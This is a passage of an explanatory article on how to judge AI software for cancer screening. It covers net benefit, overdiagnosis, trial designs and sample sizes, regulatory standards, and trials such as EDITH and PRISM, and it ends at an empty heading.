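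Van Calster and colleagues calculate the net benefit of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 of 894 women for more extensive surgery, and 414 of those flagged had cancer. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone the more extensive surgery. People would choose different thresholds, so *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recommends comparing a model with treating everyone and treating no one across a range of thresholds.

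A model with a higher AUC can have a lower net benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have cancer, and the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk. Model 1 sorts people into three groups. The top group has 60 people with cancer and 45 without, the middle group 30 and 135, and the bottom group 10 and 720. Model 1 has the higher AUC, but it gives the middle group a risk of 8% when the true figure is 18%, so those people don't get a biopsy. Model 2 has only two groups, with 80 people with cancer and 180 without in the top one, but it is well calibrated and has the higher net benefit.

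| | AUC | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.89 | 60 | 45 | 60 − 45/9 = 55 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 80 | 180 | 80 − 180/9 = 60 |
| Model 1 after recalibration | 0.89 | 90 | 180 | 90 − 180/9 = 70 |

Recalibrating Model 1 makes it the best choice without changing its AUC at all.

### How net benefit rewards overdiagnosis

Net benefit still depends on what counts as a true positive. Suppose 10 of the 20 cancers Model 2 misses are harmless, and an update lets it find those 10 with no more false positives. Its net benefit rises from 60 to 70 per 1,000, just as it would if the 10 cancers were lethal.

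A higher threshold doesn't fix this. People who know that some cancers are harmless may want a biopsy only if their risk is at least 20%, and using that higher threshold gives false positives more weight. But two models with the same numbers of true and false positives at that threshold have the same net benefit, even if one finds dangerous cancers and the other finds harmless ones.

One remedy is to subtract overdiagnosed cases from the score instead of adding them. If the 80 cancers that Model 2 already found were all dangerous, and each overdiagnosis does half as much harm as finding a dangerous cancer does good, the update would lower the score from 60 to 55. But this requires an estimate of how many additional cancers are harmless, which can't be made from biopsy reports.

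Another approach is to count outcomes directly, which randomised data allow. In the prostate trial, giving hormone therapy to all of 1,000 men would prevent the cancer from spreading in about 39 of them within 15 years. Treating only the 340 men whom the model selects would prevent about 36 of those cases. If up to 20 courses of hormone therapy are acceptable to prevent one case, the net benefit is 39 − 1,000/20, or −11, for treating everyone and 36 − 340/20, or 19, for treating the selected men. This calculation doesn't count diagnoses, so a model can't improve its score by finding more disease.

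### Are outcomes practical to use?

Outcomes are often rare, and they take a long time to appear. The statin data contained only 288 heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths among 4,149 people. The prostate trial needed about 15 years of follow-up, and treatment may have improved by the end of it.

Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of patient records aren't ready for large-scale training, and expect the change to take years. They point to a new free dataset that follows about 400,000 critical care patients before, during and after intensive care. Critical care is a sensible place to start because many of these patients recover or die within weeks. The dataset doesn't show that the approach would work for cancer screening, where outcomes take much longer and doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose.

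Larger datasets don't remove confounding, which arises when treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records don't show. Kaul and Khurshid propose checking for it by testing whether a model trained on records can predict the results of randomised trials. A model that had learned that asthma patients in intensive care rarely die of pneumonia, but not why, should fail such a test. But trials can be small and have strict entry rules, and they mostly measure average effects. There are also few screening trials to test against.

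Critics also object that diagnosis and prognosis are useful in themselves, and that medical AI has succeeded most in these areas. Kaul and Khurshid agree that developers should keep working on them, and note that medicine's shift towards patient outcomes in the 1990s did not end laboratory research. Van Geloven and colleagues accept that ordinary risk predictions can help with planning care or giving a patient psychological support, since neither use changes the treatment.

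A diagnosis can be a step towards predicting an outcome. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) multiply the probability of each possible diagnosis by the risk that goes with it, and add up the results. In their hypothetical example, a patient with chest pain most likely has acid reflux (52%), which carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. But there is a 30% chance of something serious, such as a blocked artery, and the patient's overall risk is 5.6%.

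The calculation works only if a diagnosis carries the same risk however it was made, and overdiagnosis breaks this condition. Suppose 30% of past breast cancers would have been fatal without early treatment. If a model gives a woman a 60% chance of cancer, the calculation puts her risk of dying without early treatment at 18%. But if the model is picking up faint tumours that radiologists used to miss, and only 5% of those would be fatal, her risk is 3%. To find out which figure is right, researchers need to know what happens to similar women the model didn't check.

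## Which trial designs show whether detection helps?

Some studies of detection software take only days because researchers run it on old scans, but they count overdiagnosed cancers as successes. Trials that randomise hundreds of thousands of people and count deaths avoid this problem, but take a decade or more. A few less familiar designs provide much of the same information as these trials with far fewer people.

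### Running the software on old scans

In a retrospective accuracy study, researchers run the software on stored scans from people whose diagnoses they already know. Freeman and colleagues reviewed the mammography studies available in 2021, and results differed sharply by study design. Three large studies compared AI with the decisions radiologists had originally made about 79,910 women, and 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. In five small studies, radiologists read a special set of mammograms in a laboratory, and all five AI systems were more accurate than the radiologists. Almost half the women in the small studies had cancer (520 of 1,086), compared with fewer than one in 100 at ordinary screening. The systems are long out of date, but the contrast is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure reported without a description of the study.

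These studies also reward software for repeating past overdiagnosis. A harmless tumour counts as cancer in old records only if the original radiologist noticed it. Software then gains a true positive for flagging that tumour and loses sensitivity for ignoring it. If the software flags a harmless tumour that the radiologist passed over, there is usually no biopsy on record, so the study counts a false positive. These studies therefore can't show how much new overdiagnosis the software would cause in use.

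### Reading every scan both ways

In a paired study, new patients have their scans read with and without AI, and doctors investigate anyone whom either method flags. The Spanish and British breast screening studies published in March 2026 used this design. Freeman and colleagues consider it much less prone to bias, because doctors can biopsy a tumour even if the radiologist did not notice it.

A paired study also needs relatively few people. Suppose radiologists find 6 cancers per 1,000 women and AI finds 7, of which 5.5 are the same cancers. A trial that gave each woman only one kind of reading would need about 101,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A paired study would need about 16,000 women in total, because the cancers that both methods find add no noise to the comparison.

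In a paired study, overdiagnosis counts entirely in the software's favour, because any harmless tumour that only the AI flags is biopsied and counted as a cancer the radiologists missed. The study can describe the additional cancers by size, grade and type, but it can't show what would have happened to the women without AI.

### When accuracy is enough

In *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009) call long-term randomised trials of testing plus treatment the ideal evidence in principle. Running one for every new test would be impossible, and often pointless. Lord, Irwig and Simes had set out in 2006 when researchers can do without such trials. By Bossuyt's summary, they argue that accuracy studies are sufficient if the new test is safer or more specific than the old one and about equally sensitive, because the new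 test then finds the same patients, and earlier trials have already shown whether treating them works. Accuracy studies would therefore be enough for software that lets one radiologist find the cancers that two used to find.

A more sensitive test is harder to judge because the extra patients it finds were not in those earlier trials. Suppose an old test finds 80 tumours per 10,000 people, and a trial has shown that finding them prevents 8 deaths. A new test finds the same 80 and 20 more. If the 20 are like the 80, finding them should prevent about 2 more deaths. If 15 of them would never have caused symptoms and the other 5 would have been just as curable later, finding them prevents no more deaths. An accuracy study could not distinguish these cases, because the new test finds 100 tumours in both.

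In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues give the example of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. CT scans detect milder cases than the older kind of scan did, and in these additional patients the harms of treatment could outweigh its benefits. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* describes a similar difficulty with infections, where a test's sensitivity depends on which part of the disease spectrum it can detect and which part the study's patients came from.

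*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* lists the evidence researchers need before they can infer a benefit from higher sensitivity, including evidence that the additional patients detected have a substantial risk of harm from the disease and that treatment would do them more good than harm. Researchers can assess that risk by following people with different test results and comparing their outcomes.

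Bowel screening is a case where the argument works well. Many programmes replaced the old stool test for hidden blood with a newer one, the faecal immunochemical test, although no trial had measured the new test's effect on deaths. Webb and colleagues give four reasons for the change. Trials had shown that the old test reduced deaths from bowel cancer. Doctors understood how advanced adenomas turn into cancer. More people were willing to take the new test. When both tests flagged the same share of people, more of those flagged by the new test had cancer or an advanced adenoma.

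Overdiagnosis could in theory explain the last of these, but later evidence makes it unlikely to be the only explanation. *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) cites a French study in which interval cancers fell sharply after the switch. The new test was evidently finding cancers that would soon have caused symptoms.

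### Randomising who gets the new test

Irwig and colleagues suggested in the subtitle of an editorial that new breast screening tests "may require randomised controlled trials to assess overdetection" (*Evaluating new screening tests for breast cancer*, 2006). Bell and colleagues argue more generally that the best way to assess a change to a screening programme is a randomised trial within the programme (*Assessment of changes to screening programmes*, 2015).

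Randomisation gives researchers a control group that never had the new test, so they can compare what happens to the two groups afterwards. But if they compare only the number of cancers found in each group, an overdiagnosed cancer still counts as a success, as it did in the paired study.

The first thing to compare is interval cancers. Farber and colleagues suggest reading them together with the number of cancers found at screening:

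| | Interval cancers fall | Interval cancers stay the same or rise |
|---|---|---|
| More cancers found at screening | The programme is missing fewer dangerous cancers | The additional cancers may be harmless or slow-growing |
| Fewer cancers found at screening | The programme may be overdiagnosing fewer people | The programme is missing more dangerous cancers |

A result in the top right cell of the table may only mean that the trial was too small or too short to detect a fall in interval cancers, a problem MASAI also had. Several studies of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, had results in this cell. In an Italian randomised trial that Farber and colleagues describe, tomosynthesis found significantly more cancers, but interval cancers did not differ significantly. That result is consistent with either earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis. Interval cancers did fall in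 two other studies, from Sweden and the United States.

The top left cell does not rule out overdiagnosis either, because a test can increase detection of both dangerous and harmless cancers.

The next screening round can help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. The MASAI team will study that round and, in the longer term, how many women develop advanced cancer, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Counting late-stage cancers, as NHS-Galleri did, takes longer than counting interval cancers. A fall in late-stage cancers also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths or rule out overdiagnosis.

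### How many people does it take to count deaths?

Deaths from the disease per person randomised are the most convincing outcome, because overdiagnosis can't lower them. The difficulty is their rarity. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that die of the disease. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and, if there is none, a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction.

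Suppose a new test reduces deaths from 3.0 to 2.7 per 1,000, a fall of 10%. The sample-size formula gives about 495,000 people per group, or nearly a million in all. About 1,485 people would die in the control group and 1,337 in the tested group. That is a gap of about 150 deaths, but chance alone would often separate two identically treated groups of this size by 50 or more.

The required number rises steeply as the effect shrinks. Detecting a 20% fall in deaths would take about 117,000 people per group, and detecting a 5% fall would take about two million. AI has to improve on screening programmes that already find most detectable cancers, so its additional effect on deaths is probably at the small end of this range. Non-attendance raises the required number further. If only 70% of the people invited take the test, a 10% fall among them becomes a 7% fall in the whole group, and the trial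 needs about a million people per group instead of 495,000.

*Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* describes a British trial that planned to randomise 195,000 women, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in breast cancer deaths over ten years. It had difficulty recruiting new centres and stopped at 160,921 women, which reduced that chance to 73%.

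### Waiting for the control group to catch up

Stop-screening trials directly measure how many people a test overdiagnosed, which death counts don't show. Researchers screen one group for a fixed period, then stop and wait for lead time to run out before making the subtraction described earlier.

After screening stops, the excess of diagnoses in the screened group can take many years to fall close to the number of overdiagnosed cases. Suppose the screened group has 120 more diagnoses than the control group when screening stops, 20 of them of harmless disease. The other 100 cases would have caused symptoms after four years on average, with the same chance of doing so in each year. The excess would be 49 after five years, 28 after ten and 22 after fifteen.

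Waiting also adds noise, because both groups keep developing cancers unrelated to the earlier screening. If each group has 300 such cancers a year, the ten-year totals will often differ by 70 or more by chance, which is enough to hide an excess of 28. The design works best when the excess is large, as it was for neuroblastoma, or when researchers can exclude most of the unrelated cancers.

The control group must also go without the test until the end of follow-up. That is acceptable for a new test of unknown value, but a country can't easily withhold mammography for fifteen years from women who already have a right to it. A trial of AI in breast screening could instead withdraw the software and have radiologists read both groups' later mammograms in the usual way.

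### Randomising only where the tests disagree

In an ordinary trial, most participants add only noise because their care would be the same in either group. For example, if AI and the radiologist agree that a mammogram is normal, the woman goes home whichever group she is in. A more efficient trial gives everyone both tests, then randomises and follows up only the people whose results differ. In *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) suggest calling this a randomised discordance trial. In one published example, this design needed just over a quarter as many recruits as an ordinary trial.

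*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (Elzner, Pepić and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial of two scans for blocked fallopian tubes in women trying to conceive. It assumes that the scans disagree for 8.4% of women, and that 58% of those women have a baby if doctors follow the first scan, compared with 48% if they follow the second. The trial would have to scan 9,286 women but randomise only the 780 whose scans disagree. Across all the women, the difference is only 0.84 percentage points, and by the formula above an ordinary trial would need about 111,000 women to detect it.

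The same principle applies to deaths, although they are rarer than births. In the earlier example, a test reduces deaths from 3.0 to 2.7 per 1,000. If AI alone flags 2% of people, and 0.6 of the 3.0 deaths would occur among them, the flagged group would have 30 deaths per 1,000. If acting on the result would prevent half of these deaths, the rate would fall to 15 per 1,000. Researchers would then need to randomise only about 3,100 flagged people, found by testing about 153,000, instead of randomising 990,000.

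The untreated half in this design would also show what happens to people whom AI flags and nobody investigates, which medical records almost never do. If the treated half still had more diagnoses after many years, the difference would be overdiagnosis, undiluted by the other 98% of people. Developers could also train models on the untreated half's outcomes.

The ethical problem is that researchers would know of a positive result and do nothing about it. *Researching New Methods of Screening for Adverse Pregnancy Outcome* proposes such a trial in pregnancy, in which women at high risk of complications would either receive an intervention or have their result concealed. In its example, concealment reduces the number of participants needed by 60%. If the trial finds no benefit, concealment also lets researchers tell whether the test or the treatment failed.

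The best defence of concealment is that, without the trial, the radiologist's "normal" would have stood and nobody would have recalled the woman. Doctors also don't yet know that recalling her would help. But a woman whose mammogram was marked as suspicious and who later developed advanced cancer might reasonably feel that the researchers had betrayed her. Researchers could exempt the most suspicious results and recall all those women, but the trial could not then show whether recall helps them. Doctors who see the results before randomisation might also bias the trial by keeping particular patients out. Hooper and colleagues point out that randomising people before the tests avoids this bias and, with the right analysis, is just as precise.

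### Testing stored samples

If a trial stores the control group's samples without testing them, as NHS-Galleri did, researchers can test them years later to identify the people who would have had a positive result. Nobody has to conceal results in the meantime, because the samples haven't been tested.

*More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* (Sasieni and Brentnall, 2024) describes two ways to use stored samples. An "intended-effect" analysis tests every stored sample and compares outcomes only among people with positive results. A "targeted" analysis tests samples only from people who had the outcome of interest, such as a death from cancer, and compares the number of deaths after a positive test. Both assume that the test does not change outcomes for people with negative results, so their deaths only add noise to the comparison.

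The table gives some of their estimates of how many people each group needs, this time for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The first row uses data from a completed trial that did not in fact store samples.

| Question | Ordinary analysis | Targeted | Intended-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does CT screening reduce lung cancer deaths? (American lung trial) | 28,514 | 21,925 | 21,497 |
| Does a multi-cancer test reduce cancer deaths by 15%? | 79,190 | 36,580 | 33,053 |
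| Does it reduce deaths from a wider range of cancers by 7%? | 208,856 | 73,879 | 61,255 |
| Does one round of the test overdiagnose people? | 558,784 | 108,915 | 51,288 |

The gain is larger when a smaller share of the relevant events follows a positive test. In the lung trial, 79% of lung cancer deaths followed a positive test, so leaving out the rest helped only a little. In the last row, 18% of cancers follow a positive test, and an intended-effect analysis needs less than a tenth as many people as the ordinary one. Overdiagnosis in this scenario increases the number of cancers by only 4% overall, but by 20% among people with positive results.

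Testing costs can cancel out the savings. Sasieni and Brentnall estimate that a targeted analysis of cancer deaths in NHS-Galleri might require tests on about 2,500 stored samples, and an intended-effect analysis about 200,000. At the commercial price of $945 per test, that is about $2.4 million compared with $189 million. The trial investigators plan to use the targeted analysis. Storage might alter the samples, which researchers can check by storing spare blood from the tested group and testing it again. If people in the control group guess that nobody is testing their blood and stop giving it, the two groups are no longer comparable, and researchers may have to use only the first round of samples.

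Mammograms suit this approach even better than blood because hospitals already keep them, they don't deteriorate, and running software on them costs little. The MASAI team is already running its AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists performed on high-risk and low-risk examinations. Researchers could use the same scores to find the control-group women whom the software would have flagged and compare them with the flagged women in the AI group.

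However, an analysis of positive results alone assumes that the test does not affect people with negative results. This assumption fits AI badly, because software can affect them if radiologists look less carefully at mammograms it has labelled normal, as may have happened in PRAIM. The analysis would miss any cancers the radiologists overlooked, so researchers would need to report the ordinary comparison as well.

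Late testing still leaves some ethical difficulty, because researchers must decide whether to tell people in the control group that their old sample was positive. Sasieni and Brentnall note that many of those still without a diagnosis years later will have had a false positive, so telling them could cause needless anxiety. Telling them would also amount to delayed screening and spoil the long-term comparison. But some will have a cancer that doctors could still treat. Participants ought to know the policy before they join.

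### Clusters, staged introduction and registers

Randomising clinics is sometimes easier than randomising patients. A hospital may be unable to switch its software on and off between patients, and staff who learn from it may treat the control group differently, as critics said of the INFANT trial. *The Edinburgh randomised trial of screening for breast cancer* describes a trial that randomised women in clusters by family doctor. Women in the same practice resemble each other, so each adds less information than an unrelated woman would, and the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises individuals, where m is the cluster size and ρ measures the resemblance. With practices of 1,000 women and a ρ of only 0.001, the number roughly doubles. Patients also have less choice, because they may have to change clinics to avoid the software.

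In a stepped design, like that of the Saudi sepsis trial, every site eventually adopts the new test, but in random order. Managers like the design because no site misses out, and Webb and colleagues suggest something similar for gathering data on deaths after a promising result on an earlier outcome. But the control group disappears once the last site switches. If that happens after two years, the comparison covers only two years, which may be enough for sepsis but is far too short for overdiagnosis or cancer deaths. Researchers must also separate the effect of the test from everything else that changes over time. Norway introduced breast screening in stages and reorganised breast cancer care along with it. Researchers could separate the two effects only because they could compare screened areas with unscreened areas from the same years.

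National registers make long follow-up much cheaper. *The Danish Cardiovascular Screening Trial (DANCAVAS)* describes a plan to select about 45,000 men from the civil register and invite a third of them to heart and artery screening, without contacting the rest. This number of men was enough to look for a fall as small as 5% in deaths from all causes, because so many older men die within ten years. Follow-up can also be almost complete. *Five year mortality in an RCT of a lung cancer biomarker* reports outcomes for 99.9% of 12,208 participants. But registers record deaths and diagnoses better than they record anxiety, complications or unnecessary biopsies.

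The men in the Danish control group were not to be told that they were in a trial. That seems defensible, since their care did not change and researchers only used existing records. Withholding this information is harder to defend when the trial changes someone's care. Critics of an English trial that extended the age range for breast screening complained that the women might not realise they were in a trial.

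### What if the software changes during the trial?

A trial that runs for 5 to 15 years will outlast most versions of the software it tests. In *A framework to evaluate proposals to change a screening test*, Taylor-Phillips, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that screening trials are already often based on outdated tests, and AI changes faster than most tests do. Researchers can freeze the software to get a clear result, but the product they tested may no longer be on sale. If they let the developer update it during the trial, the result is an average over several versions.

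A trial's average results can mislead if the model changes partway through. Suppose the first version prevents 0.3 deaths and overdiagnoses 1 woman per 1,000, and an update halfway through doubles the overdiagnosis without preventing any more deaths. The trial's average will be 0.3 deaths prevented and 1.5 women overdiagnosed per 1,000, which understates the harm of the version clinics now use. Changing the threshold can have the same effect, even if the model stays the same. Researchers should at least record the version and threshold used for each scan, and keep a working copy of every version.

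If a trial has shown that one version of an AI model helps patients, researchers can run that version and the next one on the same scans and examine where they disagree. Bowel screening programmes evaluated the new stool test in a similar way. If the new version flags the same cancers with fewer false positives, researchers don't need another trial to show that it helps. They can also run it on the old scans from the trial's control group to see whether it would have flagged the women who later died. This wouldn't prove that flagging them would have saved them, but a version that missed most of them would be very unlikely to do better than its predecessor.

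If the new version mainly finds additional small lesions, the earlier trial no longer shows whether detection helps, and Bell's advice to randomise within the programme applies. Programmes could do this routinely for software updates by assigning each woman's scan at random to the old or new version before switching everyone over. As noted above, a comparison of interval cancer rates like MASAI's would need about 590,000 women per group. A programme that screens two million women a year could enrol both groups in about seven months, but would then have to wait for interval cancers to appear. Farber and colleagues note that false positives often rise temporarily while staff get used to a change, so the first few months may not be typical.

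### What trials of medical AI have measured

Few trials of medical AI have used the more demanding designs, and Topol's review of 88 randomised trials found none with deaths as its main outcome. The long wait for enough deaths to count is a good reason to use other outcomes in cancer screening, but not in hospital care, where researchers can often count deaths within months.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
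|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy study | Whether the software agrees with past diagnoses | What it would find in people who never had a biopsy |
| Paired reading of every scan | How many more cancers and false positives it produces, and of what kind | What would have happened to the additional patients without AI |
| Randomised trial, counting detections | How staff and software perform together in practice | Whether the additional cancers mattered |
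| Randomised trial, counting interval cancers and the next round | Whether some of the additional cancers would soon have surfaced | Whether finding them early prevents deaths |
| Randomised trial, counting late-stage cancers | Whether fewer cancers reach a late stage before diagnosis | Whether those patients live longer, or how many people were overdiagnosed |
| Randomised trial, counting deaths | Whether early detection prevents deaths from the disease | How many people were overdiagnosed, unless diagnoses are also followed for long enough |
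| Stop-screening trial | How many people were overdiagnosed, after a long wait | A small amount of overdiagnosis, unless the trial is very large |
| Randomising only disagreements | What acting on the new test's additional results does to patients | Effects on people for whom the tests agree |
| Testing stored samples or scans | Deaths prevented and overdiagnosis, with fewer participants | Effects on people who test negative |
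| Randomised clusters or staged introduction | The effect on a whole service, including how staff behave | Long-term effects, if every site soon adopts the test |

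## What evidence do regulators and screening programmes ask for?

A company can sell detection software once a regulator accepts that it is safe and works as described. Whether to use it on millions of healthy people is a separate decision, which many countries leave to a screening committee or an expert panel. Regulators mainly want to know whether the software finds disease accurately, while the committees and panels also want to know whether people end up better off.

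### Permission to sell

In the United States, most detection software reaches the market through a process called 510(k). The developer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which means it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. In January 2020 the FDA moved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms out of its highest-risk class and wrote specific rules for it. Under those rules, developers must show that clinicians read images more accurately with the software, as judged by measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve. They don't have to show that patients live longer or that any additional cancers found with the software needed treatment.

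Developers often run a reader study, in which a small group of radiologists reads the same past mammograms with and without the software. In 2021, Freeman and colleagues found three such studies, with 7 to 14 radiologists each. In these studies, as in other accuracy studies, finding a harmless tumour counts as a success. Under the 510(k) process, a later product only has to do as well as the earlier one, so the same problem can carry over to it.

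The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires evidence of clinical benefit, but its definition of clinical benefit includes "outcome(s) related to diagnosis", so accurate detection can be enough. Developers must also keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for training data, accuracy and human oversight, but it doesn't require a trial of patient outcomes either.

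A reasonable argument for these standards is that software companies don't control who is screened, how often, or how doctors treat what they find, and whether finding a cancer helps someone depends on all three. But companies have little reason to produce evidence that nobody requires. *A rapid review exploring the effectiveness of artificial intelligence for cancer diagnosis*, by Wale, Shaw and colleagues, examined in detail 28 studies of established AI models for breast, lung and prostate cancer. All 28 measured accuracy, and none reported patient outcomes or harms.

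### The UK National Screening Committee

The UK National Screening Committee advises the four UK governments on whether to start, change or stop screening programmes. Its *What the UK NSC looks for when considering new screening tests* (2026) says that a new test must have regulatory clearance and peer-reviewed evidence before the committee will consider it. The evidence must cover analytical validity (whether the test measures what it claims to in the laboratory), clinical validity (how well it identifies people with the condition in the population to be screened) and clinical utility (its effect on the whole screening process, including benefits, harms and costs). Regulators' accuracy requirements mostly concern analytical and clinical validity.

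The committee's decision on prostate cancer shows how much clinical utility can matter. PSA screening reduced prostate cancer deaths by 13% in the European trial, which is stronger evidence of benefit than any AI system for reading mammograms has. Yet *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) records that the committee decided against screening men in general because this was "likely to cause more harm than good". The main harms were incontinence and erectile dysfunction in men who did not need treatment. The committee recommended regular PSA tests only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers.

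About 900 members of the public had responded to the committee's consultation, and many wanted screening for all men. Some described how a PSA test had helped them. Many respondents also thought that the committee's model had assumed a certain amount of overdiagnosis, when in fact the model had predicted it. (The prediction still depends on what the model assumes about how tumours grow.)

The UK National Screening Committee commissioned Freeman and colleagues' 2021 review, which concluded that the evidence was not good enough to judge how accurate AI would be in a screening programme. The committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned that the wrong systems "could increase the harms of breast screening". *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) stresses that AI should maintain or improve specificity.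 That would protect women from false positives but not from overdiagnosis.

The UK National Screening Committee (2023) sponsored a call for researchers to test AI prospectively in breast screening. Two human experts still read each mammogram in the British programme. Zhang (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua that the health service will change this only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice.

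The committee has not recommended multi-cancer blood tests. Its *Multi-cancer tests in screening* (2025) acknowledged that screening trials have traditionally taken one or two decades and that faster methods are needed, but said this should not lead to "a watering down of standards". LabMedica's *Position Statements Outline Evidence Standards for Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2026) summarises two position statements the committee published in May 2026. Randomised trials that show a fall in deaths remain the benchmark. A fall in late-stage cancers can inform a decision but can't yet replace evidence on deaths. The committee also wants trials to report results for each type of cancer where possible. By May 2026, no country had introduced such a test in an organised screening programme.

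### The US Preventive Services Task Force

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, grades preventive services by the size of their net benefit and how certain the panel is of it. In 2024 it recommended mammography every two years from age 40 to 74, with a B grade. It found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against additional ultrasound or MRI for women with dense breasts, although both find cancers that mammograms miss. It did not grade AI reading of mammograms, and it has made no recommendation on multi-cancer blood tests.

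The task force has less control over AI than the British committee does. The United States has no national breast screening programme, so each clinic decides whether to buy FDA-cleared software and doesn't need the task force's approval to change how it reads mammograms.

### EDITH

The British trial that followed the 2023 call is EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which began recruiting in November 2026. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, it will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres and randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods:

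| Group | How staff read the mammograms |
|---|---|
| Control | Two experts, without AI |
| AI as second reader | One expert, then AI looks for missed cancers |
| AI first | AI scores each mammogram; one expert reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest |

If readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, human experts decide. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the women will not know which method was used. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random from those in the trial.

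The trial's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Overdiagnosed cancers therefore count towards the improvement. A system that found the same cancers as two experts with much less work would not pass the test for better detection, though it would cause no extra overdiagnosis. The trial will measure workload and cost separately.

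Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the EDITH trial and chairs the screening committee's research group, has said the researchers want to avoid overdiagnosis (The New Statesman, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). The trial collects some of the data needed to look for it. The researchers will record the size, type and grade of each cancer, count interval cancers over three years, and compare detection rates at the next screen. The registered outcomes do not include late-stage cancers or deaths.

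EDITH has 220,000 women in each group, about four times as many as MASAI. If 3 per 1,000 women in the control group have an interval cancer within three years, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15% lower rate in either AI group.

Overdiagnosis would be harder to detect. Suppose standard reading leads to 17 diagnoses per 1,000 women over two screens and the three years between them, or 3,740 in the control group. Suppose also that AI finds 220 additional cancers at the first screen. The trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting the excess in total diagnoses if all 220 were harmless, and about a 25% chance if half were. Randomising by clinic day instead of by woman could lower these chances slightly.

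The timing could also spoil the comparison. The researchers will analyse detection when recruitment ends, before they have counted the interval cancers. If recruitment takes three years, it will end in late 2029 or soon after, but the last women recruited will not be due for their next screen until late 2032. If the health service adopts AI as soon as the detection results come out, most of the control group will be screened with AI next time. The difference in total diagnoses could then disappear even if AI had overdiagnosed women, as happened in the mammography trials that screened their control group at the end.

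### PRISM

The main American trial is PRISM, led by researchers at UCLA and UC Davis. It randomly assigns hundreds of thousands of mammograms to a radiologist working alone or to a radiologist using Transpara, the system tested in MASAI. The researchers want to know whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers and recall fewer women who don't have cancer.

PRISM is useful because a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so European results may not apply there. But it is poorly suited to detecting overdiagnosis. Many American women have a mammogram every year. If the trial randomises each mammogram separately, half of the women whose mammograms are read without AI one year will have them read with AI the next, and soon no group will have gone without AI. Even if women stayed in the same group, the researchers would have to follow them for years to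 see whether the number of cancers diagnosed in the control group caught up.

### What can monitoring pick up after adoption?

The earliest evidence comes within months of a programme adopting AI, from the types of cancer it finds. Freeman and colleagues note that detecting low-grade DCIS is more closely associated with overdiagnosis, while detecting grade 3 cancers is more likely to be associated with fewer deaths. A rise mainly in low-grade disease would be an early warning of overdiagnosis, but not proof.

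Counting interval cancers takes longer but is more informative. Suppose that screening finds 7 cancers per 1,000 women in each round, and that 3 more, the interval cancers, surface in the three years before the next round. The programme then adopts AI and finds one additional cancer per 1,000 women in the first round. The table compares two possibilities. In the first, AI only brings diagnoses forward. Without it, half of the additional cancers would have surfaced before the next screen, and radiologists would have found the other half at that screen. In the second, all the additional cancers are harmless, and half as many new harmless ones become detectable by the next screen.

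| Cancers per 1,000 women | Before AI | Earlier diagnosis, round 1 | Earlier diagnosis, round 2 | Overdiagnosis, round 1 | Overdiagnosis, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Interval cancers | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |

The number of cancers found at screening would be the same in both cases, so a programme could tell them apart only by also counting interval cancers and total diagnoses.

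Programmes should also count late-stage cancers per 1,000 women invited, and do so over several screening rounds, because lead time can raise the count at first.

Monitoring a national programme could detect small changes in interval cancers because so many women are screened. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, who would have about 6,300 interval cancers at the rate in the table. A 5% fall would be too large to attribute to chance. But without a control group, nobody could be sure that AI had caused it. When New South Wales switched from film to digital mammography, interval cancers rose, and it is still unclear why. Introducing AI in stages, in random order, would avoid some of this uncertainty. One of EDITH's aims is to develop a monitoring method for use if AI is adopted nationally.

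### Should programmes wait?

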